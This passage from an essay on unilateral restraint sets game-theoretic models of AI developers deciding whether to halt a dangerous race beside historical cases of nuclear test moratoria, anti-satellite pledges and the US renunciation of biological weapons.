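At an average lag of 15, stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever. If the lag is longer and each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, neither has a reason to stop, and disaster is certain to come eventually. There is another equilibrium, in which each firm expects the other to stop today and both do, but nothing in the situation forces them to move to it. If the average lag is shorter than 15, endless racing is not an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by stopping.

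A firm that stops alone breaks even if news of its stop takes an average of 15 units to reach its rival, even though disaster is expected in one. The news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but the firm still breaks even because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the break-even lag falls to 7 units, and the news has a 19% chance of arriving first. So the less a firm fears the race, the sooner its rival must learn of a stop for stopping alone to be worthwhile.

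Stopping second is worth more than stopping first at every lag in the table, because the second firm keeps advancing during the lag while the first falls behind. So even when the lag is short enough to rule out endless racing, each firm is tempted to hold out a little longer in the hope that the other concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose from every moment of delay and the one that gives in first does worse. Fudenberg and Koh found that fast detection keeps it short. When the lag is small, outlasting the rival gains a firm about 7.5 times the lag, while each unit of joint delay reduces its payoff by about 7.5, so a firm that held out for many times the lag would lose more than it could gain by winning. On average, the firms overshoot the point where they should have stopped by an amount roughly proportional to the lag.

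### A rival that might never stop

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be one that never stops, whatever it learns. They call such a firm "crazy", but a sane firm that thought disaster unlikely would behave the same way. They use "perceived rationality" for a firm's belief that its rival is not crazy; their July draft called this "trust".

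When the average lag is 2, a firm gets 1.18 from racing. If it stops first, it gets 0.74 against a rival that will never stop, a loss of 0.44, and 3.24 against a rival that will respond, a gain of 2.07. Stopping first is therefore a good bet if the odds that the rival will respond are at least 0.44 to 2.07, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

Two firms need less trust in each other if they stop on the same date. When that date comes, a firm could keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival has stopped, waiting yields 5.45 instead of 10, a loss of 4.55. If the rival will never stop, waiting saves the firm 0.44. The firm should therefore stop as planned if the probability that its rival stops too is at least 0.44 / (0.44 + 4.55), or about 9%.

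| Trust | Odds that the rival would respond | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.10 | Both firms race forever |
| Medium | 0.10 to 0.21 | Firms willing to stop do so at once, or both race forever |
| High | Above 0.21 | A firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race on |

In the medium region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, and neither firm can improve matters by stopping alone. High trust doesn't guarantee a stop either, but it limits the chance of failure. If both firms are willing to respond, the probability that they still race forever is at most the square of 0.21 divided by the actual odds, which is about 4% at even odds.

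These boundaries are low, again because the example assumes extreme danger. A firm that thought its rival 80% likely to ignore it should still stop first. With a hazard of 0.6 and the same lag, the firm would have to think its rival at least 38% likely to respond to justify stopping first. A developer's leaders would also have to apply this reasoning to the competitor they trust least, since the danger remains if even one firm carries on.

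Doubt made commitment more effective in the models of noisy signals, because a follower that doubted the leader paid attention to the evidence. Here the leader doubts the follower, and that doubt discourages the leader from committing at all.

### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive because the rival responds sooner, which helps a firm that is thinking of stopping alone. But it also undermines an arrangement to stop together, because proof comes sooner and each firm has more reason to wait for it before stopping.

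If the odds that a rival would respond are 0.09, a probability of about 8%, there are 11 rivals that wouldn't respond for every one that would. A firm that stops loses 0.44 against each unresponsive rival, so it must gain at least 4.84 against a responsive one to make up for those losses.

| Average lag | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result |
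|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.88 | 1.01 | Stopping together is possible, and so is endless racing |
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.50 | Endless racing only |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.09 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

At a lag of 4, waiting for proof would mean a long period of danger, so a firm that expects a responsive rival to stop today stops as well. When the lag falls below about 2.3, the firms would rather wait, and they no longer stop together. A firm gains from stopping first only when the lag drops below about 0.56, so between these two thresholds better monitoring only does harm.

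Past that point, the guarantee is already weak. At a lag of 0.5, the chance that two responsive firms race forever could be as high as 90%, and even with instant news it is only guaranteed to be at most 30%. If the odds are below about 0.05, no improvement in detection would make stopping first worthwhile.

AI developers can only partly check on each other, and the improvements they can most easily get are modest. This is a problem for two companies that plan to halt on the same day, which might be better off with either much better monitoring or no improvement at all. A company that intends to stop alone, however, benefits from every reduction in the time its rivals take to find out, so it should publish whatever would help them check.

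### What the result depends on

Everything above assumes that a firm would rather stop once it knows that its rival has stopped. In the main example it would, because the hazard of 1 exceeds the gain of 0.5 from advancing. With a constant hazard of 0.4, the remaining firm would carry on forever, even if its rival's stop were immediate, irreversible and obvious to everyone. The remaining firm's choice depends on its own estimate of the danger. A developer doesn't raise that estimate merely by stopping, although its rivals may take the sacrifice as evidence of what it knows.

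Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm never gains proportionally more from advancing when its rival is further behind. This rules out the worst case for a developer that restrains itself, where a competitor sees it drop back and speeds up to finish alone. In their model, firms cannot speed up and there is no finish line.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. That fits a disaster during the training or testing of a more powerful system, but a system already in use may also be dangerous. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the hazard stays at whatever level it had reached when the last firm stopped, so stopping prevents only further increases. In the earlier example with a growing hazard, the benefit of preventing those increases never exceeds a rate of 0.4. A firm gains 0.5 by advancing, so a lone racer would never stop. The result holds up better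 if each active firm adds to the risk. The firms then still stop no later than the point at which one firm racing alone would find the danger too great. Both extensions assume that the firms see each other's stops immediately.

The assumption that a stop is permanent is probably the one furthest from what AI companies do when they announce a pause. A follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm's top speed, and that disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. AI models already built remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up.

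In one pattern of behaviour, racing, both firms advance at full speed forever. In another, pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. Suppose that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the average hazard that racing firms would face, as defined in the paper, is below 0.5, lasting joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did.

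In the middle range, the same slowdown can succeed or fail, depending on the rival. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an average hazard of 0.9. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader's slowdown ends the danger for good. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets a short safe interval but loses its lead, which leaves it with 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 from racing on. Even in the successful case, the rival keeps going at full speed until it has drawn level, so the leader loses its whole lead before the rival slows down.

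Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain here too. Suppose a company can keep a new model internal for some time before deploying it, so its rival learns of a sprint only at deployment. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can be an equilibrium if this lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

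Pacing holds because each firm expects that its rival, on discovering a breach, will race from then on. This is the conditional commitment described earlier, and it requires the ability to resume, which a firm gives up if it stops irreversibly. An irreversible stop is better only against a rival that would then stop too, even without the threat of a race.

### Races in which restraint goes unanswered

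Other models of the race give rivals less chance to respond. In a 2016 paper that started much of this literature, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that each decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team that chooses caution lowers the risk from its own work, but no other team can see that choice and reconsider, so the model can't be used to test whether visible restraint would spread.

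Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add market structure to this kind of model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over most work now done by human minds. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The paper lists commitment devices among the policies that can improve outcomes in some environments. But its firms also choose once and for all, so such a device would help only if it bound a firm before the others chose and the others knew about it.

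*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner takes nearly everything, a catastrophe that would hit all firms alike can have no effect on each firm's choice between racing and waiting. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to be worse off for it. If one firm in that region stopped, its rivals would treat that as having one fewer competitor.

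Whether a rival behaves like this or like one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms depends on how the danger compares with the advantage of winning. The simplest model of this choice comes from the research organisation RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first gets a larger payoff than the other. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

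Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2. The result depends on whether the shared harm is more or less than 2.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
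| One cautious, one accelerates | 3 for the cautious, 7 for the other | 1 for the cautious, 5 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If one country visibly bound itself to caution, its rival would accelerate to get 7 instead of 6, leaving the committed country with 3 instead of 5. With a cost of 3, it is a coordination game, in which each side wants to match the other. The rival of a committed country would then hold back, because it would get 6 by holding back and 5 by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues have the countries choose at the same time, so neither can move first, but their payoffs imply that a prior commitment would backfire in the first case and work in the second. They also assume that both countries assess the risk identically. If the committed country put the cost at 3 but its rival put it at 1, the rival would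 accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The threat of future acceleration can then sustain caution even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that caution leaves the countries better off until it does. The threat works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the premises of the dilemma, arguing that racing has fewer benefits than its supporters believe and makes opponents more likely to race.

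Countries and companies in the RAND model can only go fast or slow. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), two or more laboratories choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives early, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If one laboratory binds itself to a lower share, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. With three or more laboratories, the commitment also means that a head start improves the others' chances more, which is a reason to speed up.

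Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the prize relative to a laboratory's worth without it. If one of *N* equal laboratories makes a small cut, the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times that worth. With two laboratories, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that worth, with four more than 8 times, and with six more than 24 times. Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and a prize of exactly 3 times that worth, so a small cut has no effect on the others. A large cut makes them slow down, but only part of the way.

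In an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, Gan calculates that the three laboratories would spend 18 months in the most dangerous stretch of development if they raced, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all to the speed that was best for them jointly, they would spend 69 months there and the chance would fall to 6%. A laboratory that adopted the slower speed alone would reduce the risk much less. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to that speed would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

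## Unilateral halts to weapons tests, which outsiders could partly see

Nuclear-armed governments have several times stopped testing by declaration, without a treaty, and waited to see whether their rivals would stop too. These halts are about as close as history comes to repeated trials of Schelling's argument, because much the same governments faced each other each time, published their terms, and could detect most breaches.

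How well outsiders could detect a nuclear test depended on where the bomb went off. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that winds carry across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filter paper. An American plane picked up traces of the first Soviet bomb in September 1949, five days after the unannounced test. An underground explosion usually releases little debris, so outsiders rely mainly on seismographs, which record waves travelling through rock. Analysts then have to distinguish the explosion from an earthquake, which is harder when the explosion is smaller. A tester can also muffle the waves by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling.

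### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It called on the United States and Britain to do the same and reserved the right to resume if they did not. It had just completed a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so a joint halt would have suited Moscow well. The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own on 30 September.

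Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a network of some 170 control posts could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower made his own offer, saying that the United States would withhold testing "for a period of one year" from the start of treaty talks in October, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Two Soviet tests in the first days of November released him from this promise, but he kept to the halt. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and neither country announced or visibly conducted a test for the next 34 months.

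The halt was less complete at the smallest yields. American weapons scientists secretly carried out several dozen experiments that they didn't regard as tests. Each released less fission energy than a pound of TNT, far too little for a foreign seismograph to register.

Both sides had reasons to stop that had little to do with each other's promises. Each had just finished a series of tests and had results to analyse, and people around the world were alarmed about radioactive fallout. The promises grew looser as the talks dragged on. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. In December Eisenhower let his promise lapse, declaring the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promising to give notice first. France, which had joined neither halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Since France was a Western power, Moscow could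 now argue that its promise no longer bound it.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It set off more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded, at around 50 megatons. The United States responded with an underground test within about two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

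Western instruments detected the new tests promptly, but the West had missed the preparation, which must have taken months. A government that has stopped testing can keep designing bombs and preparing its test sites, so a side that plans to resume gains a head start on a rival that trusts the halt. John F. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower, said in March 1962 that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

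### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

Fifteen months later, in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy offered something very like one. He declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and added, "We will not be the first to resume". He called the declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty".

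The new pledge avoided the worst of the inspection problem because it covered only the atmosphere, where air sampling would expose a breach within days. It was conditional, and Kennedy could have reversed it with another speech. He also gave up little at the time, since both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962 and the United States could continue testing underground.

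On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected such a ban when the Western powers proposed it the previous August. Negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, 45 days after Kennedy's speech. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans had asked for seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three.

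The timing suggests the pledge may have helped, and a theory published the year before would predict such a result. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed ending the arms race through graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small steps. It names each step in advance, invites the other side to respond in kind, and carries the step out on schedule even without a promise in return. The other side must be able to verify each step. If it responds in kind, the next steps can be larger. If it tries to take advantage, the first side resists firmly on that point, then resumes offering small steps elsewhere. Throughout, the first side keeps enough weapons to retaliate against an attack.

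Unlike Schelling, Osgood wanted a government to keep taking conciliatory steps for a while without any response, because a suspicious opponent will probably dismiss the first one as a trick. The government can do this safely only if each step is small enough to do it little harm even if the opponent never reciprocates.

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of 1963 had tested a theory of this kind. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. Within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed on a direct communications link, the "hotline". The test ban followed, and then, in October, an American sale of wheat and a United Nations resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Etzioni saw these events as a chain of gestures,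 each prompting the next, that faded towards the end of the year.

The first step in his account is the weakest, because Kennedy announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Soviet government had therefore started to move before it heard the pledge. Khrushchev also had other reasons to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was becoming an open break. Chinese and Soviet delegations held bitter and fruitless talks in Moscow in the same month as the test-ban negotiations. Many of the gestures also gave up little. Missiles were replacing bombers anyway, and outsiders could not easily check whether Soviet factories had stopped building bombers.

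The treaty restrained testing less than it seemed to, because testing moved underground and both countries conducted most of the tests in their history after signing it. The pledge probably helped by showing that Kennedy wanted an agreement and was willing to say so publicly at home. There is no good evidence that it made Khrushchev accept terms he would otherwise have refused.

### Nineteen months without a match

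Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt required a much greater sacrifice. In July 1985, a few months after he became Soviet leader, he announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped as well.

Gorbachev extended the halt three times, eventually to the start of 1987, while the United States conducted more than 20 tests. In December 1986 he announced that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February, after a halt of almost 19 months.

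American officials didn't doubt that the large Soviet tests had stopped, since Western seismographs would have recorded them, but they wanted to go on testing. Ronald Reagan's administration said it needed tests to modernise its arsenal and keep it reliable, and it dismissed the halt as propaganda from a government that had just finished an intensive round of tests. Testing was the United States' best reply whatever the Soviet Union did. As long as Gorbachev kept extending the halt, the United States benefited from both its own tests and Soviet abstention, and each deadline he let pass gave it less reason to take the next one seriously.

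Washington's stated worry about verification concerned a different agreement. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was stuck in arguments over Soviet cheating. Outsiders had to estimate the force of an explosion from the seismic waves it produced. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so analysts who used a formula based on Nevada could mistake a legal Soviet test for an illegal one. A complete halt avoided this problem because any test would break it, which supports Schelling's preference for all-or-nothing limits.

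Gorbachev also let foreigners monitor the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around the test sites at Semipalatinsk and in Nevada. That July, American seismologists set up the first of three stations around Semipalatinsk, which no foreign scientist had previously been allowed to monitor from close by. They found that the ground was quiet and transmitted high-frequency waves well, so instruments inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than distant instruments could. In 1987 they recorded chemical blasts of 10 and 20 tons, hundreds of times weaker than the 5 kilotons discussed in Geneva. But after Soviet nuclear tests resumed, the Soviets had the instruments switched off during the tests.

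The stations made the Soviet halt easier to believe, but this did little to sway the Reagan administration, which already believed it. They had more effect on people who were looking for a reason to stop testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same and accepted monitoring on its territory. House leaders dropped the measure in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In 1988 each government measured the force of an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later the Senate approved the 1974 treaty. Opening the sites to inspection thus helped settle the dispute over cheating, but the Soviet halt did not lead the United States to stop testing.

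### The halts that lasted

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991, announcing a halt of one year. This time others followed.

| Country | Halt announced | Stated length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | October 1991 | One year | Russia renewed it and has announced no test since |
| France | April 1992 | To the end of 1992 | France renewed it, conducted six tests in 1995–96, then stopped for good |
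| United States | October 1992 | Nine months | Successive presidents extended it |
| China | July 1996 | Indefinite | China had tested the day before |

Congress imposed the American halt. A law of October 1992 stopped tests for nine months, then permitted a small number, mainly for safety, and banned them after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The ban was thus a conditional commitment, backed by a threat to resume testing that needed no further decision by Congress. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restriction, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, and he signed it a month before an election.

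The Russian and French halts helped the law's supporters, who could cite them. But American interests had changed more than the method of halting tests unilaterally. The Cold War was over, the Soviet Union had dissolved in December 1991, and the United States was no longer designing new warheads to keep up with it. The Soviet decision was also not entirely voluntary. After years of local protest, the leader of Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991, leaving Moscow with only an Arctic island to test on.

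China, which had not yet completed the warhead designs it wanted, kept testing until 1996. President Bill Clinton had made the American halt depend on other countries' restraint, but he maintained it after China tested in October 1993. Indian and Pakistani tests in 1998 met the law's condition for resuming American tests, and the United States still did not resume. By then American leaders preferred a world without tests whether or not everyone complied, so they did not want to carry out the threat in the law.

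### A pledge not to destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris said that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth's surface to its target without first going into orbit. The pledge has no end date and doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But it is only a policy, and the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that any administration can drop it and that Congress has never moved to make it law.

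A breach would be very hard to hide. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, the US military counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. A rival therefore needs no inspectors to check that the United States is keeping its pledge, and unlike the 150-kiloton limit, the pledge leaves little doubt about what counts as a breach. But a rival cannot tell from debris whether a country can still destroy satellites, and the United States can keep practising on missiles. Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju's *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the same rockets and guidance systems serve for missile defence, and that a satellite on a predictable path can be an easier target than an incoming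 missile.

About three dozen countries have since made the same promise. Canada was the first, and Germany, Japan, Britain and France followed before the end of 2022. In December of that year the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to refrain from such tests. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have ever conducted these tests. The pledge therefore spread quickly among countries that had never run such tests, but the three countries whose conduct it was meant to change did not join.

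Russia and China object that it is too narrow. They want a treaty against placing any weapon in orbit, and in a joint statement in May 2025 they named Golden Dome, the American plan for interceptors in space, as the kind of threat such a treaty would stop. The United States considers bans on whole technologies unworkable and prefers rules about behaviour. According to the Lowy Institute, each side offers a binding rule only where it would give up little that it values.

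That reading fits the American pledge. The United States had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and it relies heavily on satellites that debris could damage. Korda and Raju argue that destructive tests have limited military value for anyone. If so, a country can sensibly stop without waiting for others, but a rival learns little from this about how much that country would sacrifice for an agreement. Neither Russia nor China is known to have repeated such a test since 2022, but this is weak evidence of influence because each had destroyed a satellite with a missile only once, China in 2007 and Russia in 2021.

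In 1985 Congress barred American weapons tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union, which was already observing its own moratorium, also held off. Soviet restraint thus won an American response, though it came from legislators and against the wishes of President Reagan, who threatened the next year to veto a bill that kept the ban.

### Where testing stands in late 2026

No country except North Korea has announced a nuclear explosion since 1998, and North Korea last tested in 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, and 188 countries have signed it. It is not in force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

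In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that a department other than the Pentagon handles nuclear tests and that officials did not later clarify whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Russia also threatened to resume testing, Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and both Russia and China denied Trump's accusation that they were already testing. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

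Trump's phrase, like Kennedy's, makes American conduct depend on what others do, but the evidence of what they do is now much harder to interpret. The American government alleges that China conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic data for that day are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. The international monitoring network may miss very small explosions, and it may be unable to tell whether a faint tremor came from a nuclear bomb, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but only once it is in force. A government that resumes testing over a suspected breach could therefore be responding to an earthquake with a test that others would clearly recognize as nuclear.

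Some American efforts target this weakness. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the blast imitated a decoupled explosion, the method China is suspected of using. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also been pressing China for such visits. Visits could settle more questions than better seismographs can, as the scientists at Semipalatinsk found.

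The 2022 pledge on missiles fired from the ground still stands, but the competition in space has moved to weapons it doesn't cover. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). In October China fired a weapon from a satellite, reportedly in an attempt to shoot down a missile launched from Earth. Sources told Reuters that the test left no dangerous debris field (relayed in Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). Trump responded on 1 December that the United States also tests weapons in space. Outsiders will also have less information in future, because Russia has told the UN that it will stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military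 satellites*, 2026).

Meink said on 5 December that the United States and its allies had limited their development of space weapons "because we were really trying to keep the world from ...". Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*, reports his explanation that rivals had been testing for decades regardless, until holding back became irresponsible. Meink was defending a new weapons programme, so he had good reason to describe the earlier policy as generous and to blame China for its failure. Even on his account, though, rivals could hardly verify American restraint. The United States had deliberately kept its capabilities in orbit ambiguous, so Chinese planners could not reliably tell whether it had chosen not to build such weapons or was keeping quiet about them.

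## Unilateral disarmament that nobody could inspect

The superpowers could detect a nuclear test with seismographs and air filters, but they had no comparable way to detect a laboratory growing anthrax or a nuclear artillery shell in a bunker. Richard Nixon nonetheless gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, and George H. W. Bush gave up its nuclear artillery shells in 1991, both without asking for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after Nixon's announcement, but it promised to destroy thousands of its own warheads eight days after Bush's.

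### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon said that the United States would renounce all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and confine its research to defence. In his speech, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he demanded nothing of the Soviet Union and reserved no right to resume. He endorsed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then, and hoped other nations would follow. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use them first.

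Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted when he renounced biological weapons. He called the effects of germ warfare "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable", and a weapon with such effects is a poor one. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and was converting its laboratories to other uses. But the classified order behind the speech, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents relevant to defence. Scientists need some of a weaponised germ to test a vaccine against it, so even a purely defensive programme can look like a small offensive one.

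The Soviet government at first opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because earlier talks had always combined them with chemical weapons, but it changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. Both countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but nobody inspects whether they comply. Nixon's example probably helped bring about the treaty, so it may have influenced Soviet diplomacy, but it did not restrain the work of Soviet laboratories.

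According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The programme had existed since 1928. The expanded version used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics, and much of it ran through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that reported to the military. Biopreparat and three ministries had 40 to 50 facilities between them, including seven or eight reserve factories that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

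Western governments were slow to find out. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Firm evidence came only in 1989, about 17 years after the convention was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

### What Soviet leaders believed

Nobody outside the Russian government has seen the papers that would show why Soviet leaders chose to expand their biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists for a history published in 2012. Everyone they interviewed who had worked in a secret laboratory had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists dismissed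 this as a crude appeal to patriotism. The briefings are evidence of what the KGB wanted scientists to believe, but its chiefs may have believed otherwise.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet leaders had already approved the expansion by then, so his reaction can't explain their decision, but his complaint illustrates how little a tour of a closed site proves. Zilinskas writes that a Soviet sceptic could still suspect the Americans of closing their military laboratories and then moving the work to universities and private companies.

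American agencies gave the Soviet Union a further reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, while the United States was giving up its biological weapons, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that it had secretly kept its offensive programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year.

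Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. The 2012 history called the operation "a horrendous mistake". According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the book concluded that the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. A news report on the book, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), went further, saying that Soviet officials appeared to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing so. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. Papers written some fifteen years after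 the decision are weak evidence about what prompted it. Both accounts could be right, since false reports might have raised anthrax output in a programme that would have grown anyway.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American agencies spread reports of a secret programme after November 1969 | Well supported; Leitenberg and Garthoff both describe it |
| The KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme continued | Well supported; the scientists said so in interviews |
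| Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, urged the party to apply genetic engineering to weapons | Second-hand; Pasechnik heard about the memorandum from colleagues but never read it |
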